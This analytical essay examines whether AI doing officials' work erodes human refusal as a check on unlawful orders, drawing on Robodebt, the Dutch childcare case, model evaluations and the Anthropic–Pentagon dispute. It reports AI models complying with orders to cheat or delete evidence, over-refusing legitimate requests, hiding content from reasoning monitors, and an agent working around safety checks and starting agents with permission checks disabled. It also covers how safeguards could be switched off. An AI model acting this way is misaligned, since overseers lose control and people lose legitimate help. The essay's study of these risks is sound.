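Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 between July and December, lost her job, and then drew a benefit of $500 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. If her employer had listed the whole financial year as her period of work, the system would spread her earnings evenly across it, at $1,000 a fortnight. If that income was too high for her to get the benefit, she would appear to owe $6,500, plus a 10 percent penalty of $650, even though she owed nothing.

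A royal commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, investigated the scheme. Its overview, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), describes how Robodebt differed from earlier practice:

| | Earlier reviews | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | About 20,000 a year, those most likely to involve large overpayments | 866,857 possible overpayments from the first three years covered |
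| Who looked for evidence | A compliance officer, who could require it from employers | The recipient |
| If nobody found payslips | The officer sought payment details from the employer | The system averaged the income and raised a debt |
| Contact | The officer contacted the recipient | A letter sent the recipient online and gave no number for the compliance division |
| Period | Reviews took place every year | Reviews went back about five years |

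At the old rate, compliance officers would have needed 43 years to review the first 866,857 cases. From September 2016 the system sent 20,000 notices a week. Pilots had shown that only about 40 percent of people made contact, so the department could have predicted that averaging would decide most cases. By 27 January 2017 it had produced debts for 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those in the online scheme.

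Before Robodebt, compliance officers sometimes averaged income, but only in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement. Normally they had to find evidence before claiming that anyone owed money. An officer could therefore prevent a false debt by doing her job, without deciding that a government program was unlawful. Robodebt deliberately removed this step, because the expected savings depended on using fewer staff.

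People could still ask for a review. But Luke Baker, who reviewed decisions from 2014 to 2017, told the commission that he no longer received an explanation from the debt team and that staff had no training in reviewing averaged debts, according to The QLDR's *'Bizarre' debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees*.

### Who knew that Robodebt was unlawful

The human failures began before the software was running. In November 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. According to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, the royal commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice at the time to the Department of Human Services, which was designing the scheme. A briefing for ministers in February 2015 nevertheless stated that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that Cabinet approved the next month said it would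 not, and left out averaging.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials while that proposal was being prepared. It also found that Serena Wilson of Social Services intentionally misled the Ombudsman when he investigated in 2017. The Ombudsman's report that April concluded that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited it for the next two years as proof that the scheme was legal.

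Some staff did object. In 2017 Colleen Taylor, a front-line worker, warned inside Human Services that "we should not be the ones stealing from our customers", as quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt saga shows need for frank and fearless public service*. Under the old process, a worker who thought this could have refused to raise a debt without evidence, but once the system raised the debts, Taylor could only complain.

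Other warnings came from outside the two departments:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | A welfare organisation told the minister that averaging produced inaccurate debts | Ministers defended the scheme |
| By mid-2018 | Tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt | Human Services corrected those cases but kept averaging |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice rejected averaging | Officials never had the draft finalised |
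| March 2019 | Government solicitors found no legal basis for averaging in a court case | Human Services recalculated that person's debt and sought a further opinion |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone could not establish a debt | The government stopped relying on it in November |

The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. It had expected the wider package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

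The software had its own faults, such as deleting income details that people had already declared. But averaging worked as its designers intended, and it was people who hid the legal problem. In her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes writes of "dishonesty and collusion" and of how far public servants went to oblige ministers. In its response to her inquiry, the Australian Government accepts that institutional checks should have stopped the scheme long before the Federal Court found it unlawful.

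The threat of later punishment was also weak. The National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared four of the six people it investigated of corrupt conduct. It did not refer the other two, Withnell and Wilson, to prosecutors because there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Some of their key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal court.

Robodebt is therefore mixed evidence for the substitution argument. Automation let the government raise far more false debts than its compliance staff could have raised by hand. But the lawyers and managers who might have stopped the scheme still had their jobs, and several of them helped keep it going.

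### The Dutch childcare benefits case

In the Netherlands, software helped the tax authority choose whom to investigate, but officials caused most of the harm. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefits by their risk of error or fraud. Non-Dutch nationality was one factor that could raise the score. Officials then examined high-scoring applications by hand, with no explanation of why each had scored high. They often demanded a whole year's benefit back because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, and many parents faced debts of tens of thousands of euros.

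In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the Dutch tax authority, wrote that it had acted wrongly towards one group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. Until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court had accepted reclaiming the whole childcare benefit. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. An early estimate was that about 26,000 parents were affected, and the compensation scheme has since recognised many more.

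In this case, an official reviewed the model's score and decided what happened to the family, as many proposals for safe automation require. The model gave no reasons that the official could question, and the official worked under a harsh reading of the law. Officials could have reached a different result from the same score, so the case illustrates weak human review more than the loss of it.

### How much government work AI does

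O'Keefe and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that AI had not yet fundamentally transformed the US executive branch. But the government's inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI on 13 April 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. Agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of them, about half. They classified 445 as high-impact, meaning they can influence decisions that affect people's legal position or material interests. Veterans Affairs had 215 of these, the Justice Department 114 and Homeland Security 55.

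These figures are a poor measure of how far AI has replaced officials. One entry might be a tool that a few employees use to summarise documents, and another might affect millions of claims. Even a high-impact system may only advise the official who makes the decision. To measure the effect on noncompliance, an inventory would have to record how many people used to handle each task, how many still do, and whether those who remain can stop it.

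Project Maven, a Defense Department program that uses AI to analyse video, gives an idea of how large the change could be. Rozenshtein reports that 20 people using it can do work that once required 2,000. If that is right, 99 percent fewer people in that task could refuse to help choose a target, or could tell a reporter about it. AI has not replaced people entirely, since 20 are still needed.

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to accelerate their use of AI and remove obstacles to it. The Defense Department has since released GenAI.mil, which DiNapoli expects to hasten the military's adoption of AI. The stated aim of these plans is mostly efficiency, and they don't show that the administration intends to remove officials who might refuse orders.

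Many decisive steps still require a person. Officials certify federal payments, and prosecutors sign indictments. Rozenshtein expects courts to keep requiring a human to appear for the government. Somebody also has to give an AI system access to a database, and David Lebryk briefly held up this kind of access at the Treasury.

### Slow adoption

Governments are often slow to adopt new technology, which may give legislators time to prepare. Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, attributes the slow pace in the US government to a shortage of technical staff, old computer systems, complicated purchasing rules and poor incentives, since employees who try something new take a risk and get little reward if it works. Goldsmith was very sceptical that the government had the competence to build a presidential oracle within three to five years. Rozenshtein agreed that it could not do so across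 the whole government, but thought it could automate separate kinds of decisions, such as asylum cases.

The technical obstacles are shrinking quickly. In December 2025 Rozenshtein said that AI agents could work for five to fifteen minutes at a time, and that managing the executive branch would require planning over days or months. During 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, found that the best public models succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person many hours. METR's tasks are mainly in software, and a ministry's work is messier. Even so, purchasing rules and old databases probably now hold agencies back more than the models' limitations do.

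Delaying AI could also make its eventual adoption more dangerous. Vaintrob warns that an agency that delays may have to introduce AI in a hurry during a crisis, with less testing and fewer staff who understand it. Leaders can also claim emergency powers most easily in a crisis, and according to the Forethought paper, courts and legislatures will probably oversee AI less closely then.

### The people and companies behind the systems

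AI systems need people to install them, connect them to records and repair them. Robodebt's online system worked so badly that Human Services had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries. A similar failure in an AI system could restore some of the check that human staff provide, although temporary workers without job security would find it hard to refuse orders.

The engineers who run an AI system that does officials' work would have more power than most officials had. A single administrator could stop a whole department's work by revoking the system's access. But a leader could probably find a few loyal engineers. Kapp failed to win over the staff of entire ministries in 1920, but he might have succeeded with a dozen technicians if they had controlled the payments.

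AI suppliers could also refuse orders. The Forethought paper recommends contracts that restrict how a government may use AI, and notes that the government cannot change a supplier's terms of service on its own. Schmitz and Bryson see a danger in depending on a supplier, which could go bankrupt, lose interest in the product or use it for blackmail. A company could provide a useful check by blocking an unlawful order, but it could also block a lawful one, and voters can't remove its directors. Suppliers also don't have this power over every model. Rozenshtein points out that Meta could not stop the government from using Llama, because anyone can download the model and run it.

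### Records and audits

Schmitz and Bryson argue that well-designed AI could make bureaucracies more transparent by keeping complete, searchable records of decisions and of who was responsible for them. With these records, an inspector could find every case in which a system withheld a payment, and the instruction behind it. Officials rarely leave such evidence when they deliberately delay an order or carry out an illegal one given by telephone.

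Schmitz and Bryson also stress that digital systems don't produce these records automatically, and that agencies may not store them securely. Robodebt was digital, yet its debt notices did not explain how the system had calculated the amount. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later recommended in its *Report* (2023) that agencies publish the rules behind automated decisions.

Even a perfect log is a check only if someone outside the executive can read it and act on it. If a president controls the inspectors and can classify the log, it mainly helps him supervise his own system. The log also records an abuse after it has happened, whereas an official who refuses can prevent it. A log that a court could read immediately would be much more valuable, especially for orders that AI can carry out within a day.

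### A bureaucracy that nobody can fire

The Washington Examiner makes the opposite complaint. It agrees with Trump that the bureaucracy is slow and unaccountable, but warns in its headline that AI is making it "unfireable". This could happen if career staff or a previous administration built their own view of the rules into software that thousands of offices relied on. A new president could dismiss the head of the agency, but the software would keep rejecting the same applications until someone found and changed the relevant instructions. If only the supplier understood the system, the president would have to negotiate with that company to carry out a policy voters had chosen.

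The complaint and the substitution argument could both be right, because they concern different kinds of president. A president who takes office without engineers may find an automated agency harder to redirect than a human one, since he can't persuade or threaten software. But a president who controls the models can change how every office treats a case with a single update, whereas his predecessors had to issue a memo and rely on two million people to follow it.

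## Whether AI systems would refuse unlawful orders

When AI systems do officials' work, an unlawful order meets resistance only if the systems refuse it or someone outside them intervenes. Some current models refuse openly authoritarian requests, but refusal rates vary greatly between developers. In one test, even the strictest models usually complied when the request was presented as a routine coding task.

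### People and AI systems told to cheat

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) compared people and AI systems directly, though only with small sums at stake. The researchers asked 390 people to write instructions for an agent who would report ten die rolls for them. Higher numbers paid more, so an agent could earn extra money by lying. The researchers gave the instructions to 975 human agents, who had a financial reason to follow them, and to four AI models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3). A second game involved declaring income for a tax that went to the Red Cross.

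When told to cheat as much as possible, people complied only about 25 to 40 percent of the time, even though refusing cost them money. The models complied about 95 percent of the time on the die rolls and 60 percent on the tax returns.

The researchers then tried three warnings: a general reminder about honesty, a reminder that misreporting die rolls is dishonest, and an explicit ban on misreporting. They put each warning either in the system's standing instructions or at the end of the user's message. Most warnings reduced cheating but rarely eliminated it, and the ban in the user's message worked best. This is a problem for a government because the person giving an unlawful order writes the user's message and is unlikely to add a ban on carrying it out.

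Another experiment suggests that AI also makes it easier to ask for something improper. About 95 percent of people were honest when they reported their own die rolls, and about 75 percent were honest when they had to write explicit rules for a machine. When they only had to turn a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 percent were honest. An official who drafts an order has to spell it out, but a leader could give an AI system a vague goal, and the system could work out the unlawful steps by itself without anyone writing them down.

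The human figures are a poor estimate of how often officials would refuse, because nobody could fire these participants and most officials have far more to lose. The AI models are also old now.

### Requests to help a government gain power

In March 2026 the political scientist Andy Hall tested five newer models on requests closer to executive aggrandizement. *The Dictatorship Eval* used 138 scenarios, including requests to build a mass surveillance system and to spread disinformation. Other AI models scored the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 percent. Grok, for example, designed a court reform that would end judicial independence "while appearing to modernize the judiciary".

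At the hardest level, Hall asked for a small, ordinary change to a computer program that already served an authoritarian purpose. All five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database, and Claude added record-keeping to a system that gave worse answers to a company's critics. In one of the rare refusals, Claude would not improve a program for finding and disrupting dissidents.

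The coding result matters more for government work, because a leader can divide an unlawful plan into harmless-looking tasks. Human clerks often miss the purpose of such tasks too, but Hall made the purpose fairly obvious in the code, and an attentive programmer would probably have noticed it.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has since used Hall's test to train and evaluate its models. Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did better on it. Because the scenarios are public and Anthropic trains on the test, later scores may partly reflect familiarity with it. Hall wants to write new scenarios and keep them secret. Some other developers' models still score much lower. According to *The Alignment Tax*, a Live in the Future blog post that took its figures from the test's leaderboard in July, DeepSeek V4 Pro resisted only 11.7 percent of requests.

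*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026) tested 24 American and Chinese models on less extreme requests that involved no explicitly illegal methods. The models refused 3.1 percent of requests in which the user would gain power without taking it from anyone, and 23.6 percent of those in which the user would take it from somebody else. They refused these power grabs more often when the target was larger, from 13.8 percent for an individual to 41.3 percent for a whole society. But many power grabs are lawful, such as trying to win a rival's post, so a refusal was not necessarily the right answer. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning and sent only one message per request, whereas an official could keep trying.

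Tests in which a boss orders an AI system to break the law more closely match a career official's situation. gentic.news describes one in which a chief executive who had harmed an employee told an AI system to delete the evidence. Researchers ran the scenario ten times on each of 16 models. Twelve complied at least half the time, and seven complied every time. Some of the models were older, and gentic.news is a secondhand source, so the exact figures warrant caution.

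A leader can also tell the model that someone has approved the order, much as a leader might reassure an official with a signed legal opinion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that the model accepted claims of authorization it could not verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. A human official can call the legal department to check such a claim, but an AI system can check it only if the agency provides a way to do so.

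Making models less obedient can also make them harder to stop. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) tested whether models followed instructions even when disobeying would earn them a higher score. About 58 percent followed the instructions fully, which made them easy to exploit but also easy to stop. About 17 percent ignored the instructions, so users could neither exploit nor stop them. These models disobeyed to get a better score, not to respect the law, but a government would still have good reason to worry about any system that decides for itself which instructions to follow.

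### Whether many agents amount to many checks

An agency could run hundreds of AI agents, each with its own task, and hope that some would refuse an unlawful order. This would restore some of the protection that comes from passing an order through many offices, but only if the agents decided independently.

AI systems may not refuse unlawful orders. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), a study of environmental purchasing rules, found that agents' compliance depended on signals from other agents, managers' preferences and urgent deadlines. It concludes that training alone does not determine whether an agent will follow the rules.

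AI agents could be a much weaker check on unlawful orders if they copied one another. Suppose an order must pass through ten agents, each of which would comply 10 percent of the time on its own. If they decide independently, the order gets through about once in ten billion attempts. If each agent after the first complies 90 percent of the time when it sees the previous one comply, the order gets through almost 4 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.9^9). At that rate, a leader who can retry the order a few dozen times will probably succeed.

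Managers, colleagues and deadlines influence both officials and AI agents, but a leader can specify all three for an AI agent just by writing them into its instructions.

### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic addresses the loss of human refusal as a check on power in the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude. It writes that illegitimate seizures of power have usually needed the cooperation of many people, and that it wants Claude's refusal to provide a similar check. It compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and says Claude should refuse to help with such seizures even if Anthropic asks.

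Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the model should judge whether a use of power is legitimate by considering whether the process is fair, whether elections, courts or a free press can still hold the person to account, and whether the person is acting openly. The constitution's absolute ban covers only attempts to seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, and Claude uses its judgment about smaller steps. A rule change that slightly weakens an election commission would therefore be a hard case for Claude, as it is for officials.

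Anthropic permits Claude to refuse an order openly, but not to sabotage a task or secretly put in less effort. For now, it also tells Claude to rule out reporting misconduct to outsiders without authorization, because it does not yet trust Claude's judgment about when to do so. These limits exclude slow-walking and leaking, which answers much of the democratic objection to secret resistance, but an executive who receives an open refusal can use another model.

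The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, commits the company to not letting anyone use them for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic life. OpenAI applies these principles to all deployments of its models, which on a plain reading includes those by governments. But the principles describe what the company will allow and don't give models detailed instructions about when to refuse an official.

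Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and the company acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it. The US government has used one such line, Claude Gov, for national security work. The constitution therefore does not settle whether a model supplied to a government must refuse to help with an illegitimate use of power. Anthropic also has a "helpful-only" version of its newest model for testing, without safeguards, which shows that developers can leave out the training that makes a model refuse.

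### Anthropic and the Department of War

A supplier can also restrict a model's use by contract. Anthropic tried this with the Defense Department, leading to a public dispute in 2026.

The facts come mainly from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked for a contract that would allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two bans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans.

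On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

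The government relied on two statutes, so the case went to two courts, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief:

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, San Francisco | Temporarily blocked one designation |
| April | Federal appeals court, Washington | Refused to pause the other designation |
| 27 August | Federal district court, San Francisco | Found the first designation and the wider ban unlawful |
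| 25 September | Federal appeals court, Washington | Upheld the second designation, 2–1 |

In August, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it. She noted that the department had considered declaring the company essential to national security only days before calling it a threat, and that it kept negotiating with the company afterwards. But she wrote that the department was free to choose its supplier.

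The September decision dealt with a different legal basis. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called it a victory for Trump. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had sufficient grounds to see Claude's continued use in its systems as a security risk. The ruling kept restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. At the end of September, Anthropic was considering a further appeal. Axios had expected the government to appeal the August ruling as well, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

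### Whether a company should have a veto

The government objects on democratic as well as military grounds. Voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance, but they have no say over Anthropic's terms of service. Hegseth told the company that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, a commentary on a conservative legal blog, Eastman (2026) likewise stresses that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose limits could interfere with essential operations. MeriTalk reported that the appeals court had also been reluctant in April to manage military purchasing during a conflict.

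Anthropic argues that refusing to sell something is not a veto, because the buyer can go elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. At the appeal hearing, the company's lawyer argued that the government could just decline to buy the model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Lin's findings support Anthropic's argument, since the limits existed only in a contract. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical way to stop a use it had banned.

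The dispute is only partly about unlawful orders. The department asked for lawful uses, and Anthropic refused some of them. An official who did the same would be resisting a policy she disliked, and under most accounts of bureaucratic duty, she should obey or resign. Anthropic at least stated its objection openly and in advance. But "all lawful uses" is a weak limit if the executive's own lawyers decide what is lawful and nobody outside the executive can see how the system is used.

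The refusal did little to check the executive. Anthropic's business with the government took years to build, but Hegseth said he already had "many other vendors" who had raised no such concerns. His response also showed those vendors what they could lose by refusing. A contract dispute over two narrow uses is a poor model for how thousands of officials can resist thousands of orders.

### Law-following AI

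One proposal is to build "law-following AI", which would refuse instructions that break the law, whoever gave them and whatever the companies' views. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) explains why the threat of punishment might not be enough. Developers may not want to build in sanctions that cost them business, very capable agents may be impossible to disable, and an agent's motives may be so unlike a person's that punishment does not deter it. In theory, designing the agent to treat the law as binding would avoid these problems.

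Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* supports having AI systems refuse unlawful orders but lists unanswered questions, including which laws a model should follow and how it should decide whether an action is likely to break one. A model that had to follow every regulation might refuse to process a payment because of a missing form, while one that followed only criminal law would still carry out many abuses, such as spending money on something the budget doesn't cover. The model could prioritize court orders, constitutional rights and limits on spending, and leave minor procedural rules to human staff.

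Who interprets the law matters even more. If the model must accept the opinion of the agency's lawyers, a leader needs only one obliging lawyer to change how it treats every case. If it relies on its own reading, an engineer's training choices may decide disputed questions that belong in court. The German procedure for officials offers a compromise. The model would have to object to an order it thought unlawful but could proceed if a named superior confirmed the order in writing, which would at least make a person responsible. It would still have to refuse an order that was recognisably criminal.

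Even an accurate model would refuse many lawful instructions. Suppose an agency's AI receives a million instructions a year, 100 of them unlawful. If it refuses 95 percent of the unlawful ones and one in a thousand of the lawful ones, it will refuse 95 unlawful instructions and about 1,000 lawful ones. A small legal office could review these refusals, roughly four every working day. The reviewers would need to be independent of the leader, because otherwise they would approve the 95 unlawful instructions too.

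AI systems have already wrongly refused some requests. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether an enemy could exploit a legal limit on a military AI system if commanders couldn't easily override it.

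A model can also defer too much to rules. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested 18 versions of models from seven families on requests to get round rules that were unjust, absurd, imposed by an illegitimate authority, or open to a justified exception. The models refused 75.4 percent of the requests, even though in most cases they engaged with the reasons why the rule might not deserve obedience. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), from the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, found that models refused 34 percent of requests for material critical of restrictive governments, compared with 14 percent for permissive ones. A system that obeys the law would therefore be of little use against a leader who changes the law first, as Hungary's and India's governments did. Forethought suggests a narrower minimum, under which government AI would not help undermine the constitutional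 order, but admits that this would be hard to assess.

### Logs and automatic reports

Forethought proposes that the US government log its use of AI comprehensively and treat the logs as federal records. Currently, government contracts often require suppliers to keep no data. Deleting the logs would also become riskier, since deliberately destroying federal records can be a crime. But prosecutors who answer to the president would decide whether to bring charges.

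Claude Gov shows why a legislature would need its own copy of the monitoring records. The system gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitoring can't stop a request. This makes sense for secret work, but it means the government keeps the evidence about its own conduct.

Many AI models write out their thinking before they act, so logs of their reasoning could reveal more than an official's files, though this advantage may shrink. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning and at completing side tasks undetected. The company calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

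Few legislators would read millions of logs, so some proposals would have the AI flag abuses itself. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government systems could automatically report abuses to Congress, answer its subpoenas and comply with court orders. Forethought suggests sending alerts to congressional committees or to a court like the one that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance.

Automatic reporting would replace some of the leaks and complaints that disappear when fewer people handle an order. It would also be fairer than a leak if a statute specified in advance what the system must report and to whom. The main practical danger is false alarms, because a committee that received 1,000 mistaken alerts for every 95 real ones might stop reading them. A president could also reasonably object to sending military secrets to a large group of politicians. Reports could go first to a few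 staff who have security clearances and work for both parties.

An agency could also cut the AI system's connection to the oversight committee. If the system sent the committee a routine signal every hour, a missed signal would alert the committee. The warning would still be useless if the committee's majority wanted to protect the president.

### Several suppliers

Buying models from several companies would stop one company from controlling the government's work. Whether it would also restrain the leader depends on how the agency uses the models. Suppose each of three models independently refuses an unlawful order 60 percent of the time.

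| Arrangement | Chance that the order gets through |
|---|---|
| One model | 40% |
| Three models, and the leader can use any one that agrees | 78% |
| Three models, and all must agree | 6% |

A leader who can choose any AI supplier can keep asking until one complies, as Nixon did when he wanted Cox fired. Requiring several models to agree gives much better protection, but it would also cause many more wrongful refusals and cost more. It might be reasonable for a small number of drastic decisions, such as cutting off a region's funds. The calculation assumes that the models decide independently, which is doubtful if they have similar training or can see one another's answers.

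*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) applies an old method of preventing coups, dividing armed forces so that no commander controls them all, to the computers that run government AI. The paper argues that dividing control helps only if no single coalition can disable every way of regaining control. For example, an agency might be able to stop a misused system through either of two suppliers or the data center's owner. If the defense secretary can give orders to all three, the government has only one safeguard.

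### Human approval for coercive acts

A government could also let AI do the paperwork but require a person to approve anything coercive, such as an arrest, a benefit cut-off or the use of force. That person could refuse an unlawful order, and if they approved it, prosecutors would know whom to charge.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) warns that AI agents now act too quickly and too often for an accountable official to review each act. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent 20,000 notices a week. Spending 15 minutes on each would take 5,000 hours a week, the work of 125 full-time officials. Five officials would have 36 seconds per notice and would probably approve nearly all of them.

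For their approval to be meaningful, officials therefore need a minimum time for each case, some job protection if they say no, and an explanation from the system, which the Dutch childcare officials did not get. Forethought suggests requiring several people to authorize the gravest acts and limiting how much autonomous force any one person can command. Such rules would bring back some of the delay that AI was meant to remove, which is a reason to reserve them for coercive acts.

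### Who could switch the safeguards off

Each safeguard has an off switch, and in most cases someone who answers to the executive can reach it:

| Safeguard | Who could switch it off | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Law-following AI | The developer, engineers who retrain a downloadable model, or officials who buy a different one | A legal ban on using models that fail an independent test |
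| Logs | The agency's system administrators, or officials who classify the records | A copy that Congress or a court controls |
| Automatic reports | The agency's system administrators, or a committee that ignores the reports | A routine signal that reveals when reporting stops |
| Several suppliers | Purchasing officials, or whoever controls a shared data center | Separate computers and a rule that all models must agree |
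| Human approval | The president, if it rests on an order, or managers who set impossible quotas | A statute with minimum review times and job protection |

An AI agent might occasionally disable a safeguard without being told to. Anthropic found through monitoring that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety checks in rare cases and, even more rarely, started other agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01 percent of monitored activity, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. But an agency that gives its agents unlimited access might not notice when one of them turns off the log.

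A statute would protect all five safeguards better than an agency's own policy. According to Forethought, only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons in the United States, and the department could withdraw it at any time. Congress could attach conditions to the money that agencies use to buy AI, or approve sensitive systems one by one. Forethought sees an opportunity to do this through the defense and intelligence bills that Congress has to pass each year, though it accepts that some rules could slow the adoption of useful technology while foreign rivals continue to advance.

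Someone still has to enforce a statute. If the president controls the inspectors and his party controls Congress, he may be able to ignore it or have it repealed. Hall reaches a similar conclusion about his own test. He thinks a powerful official or the head of an AI company will always be able to get around a model's guardrails, and that only rules binding those people can restrain them.
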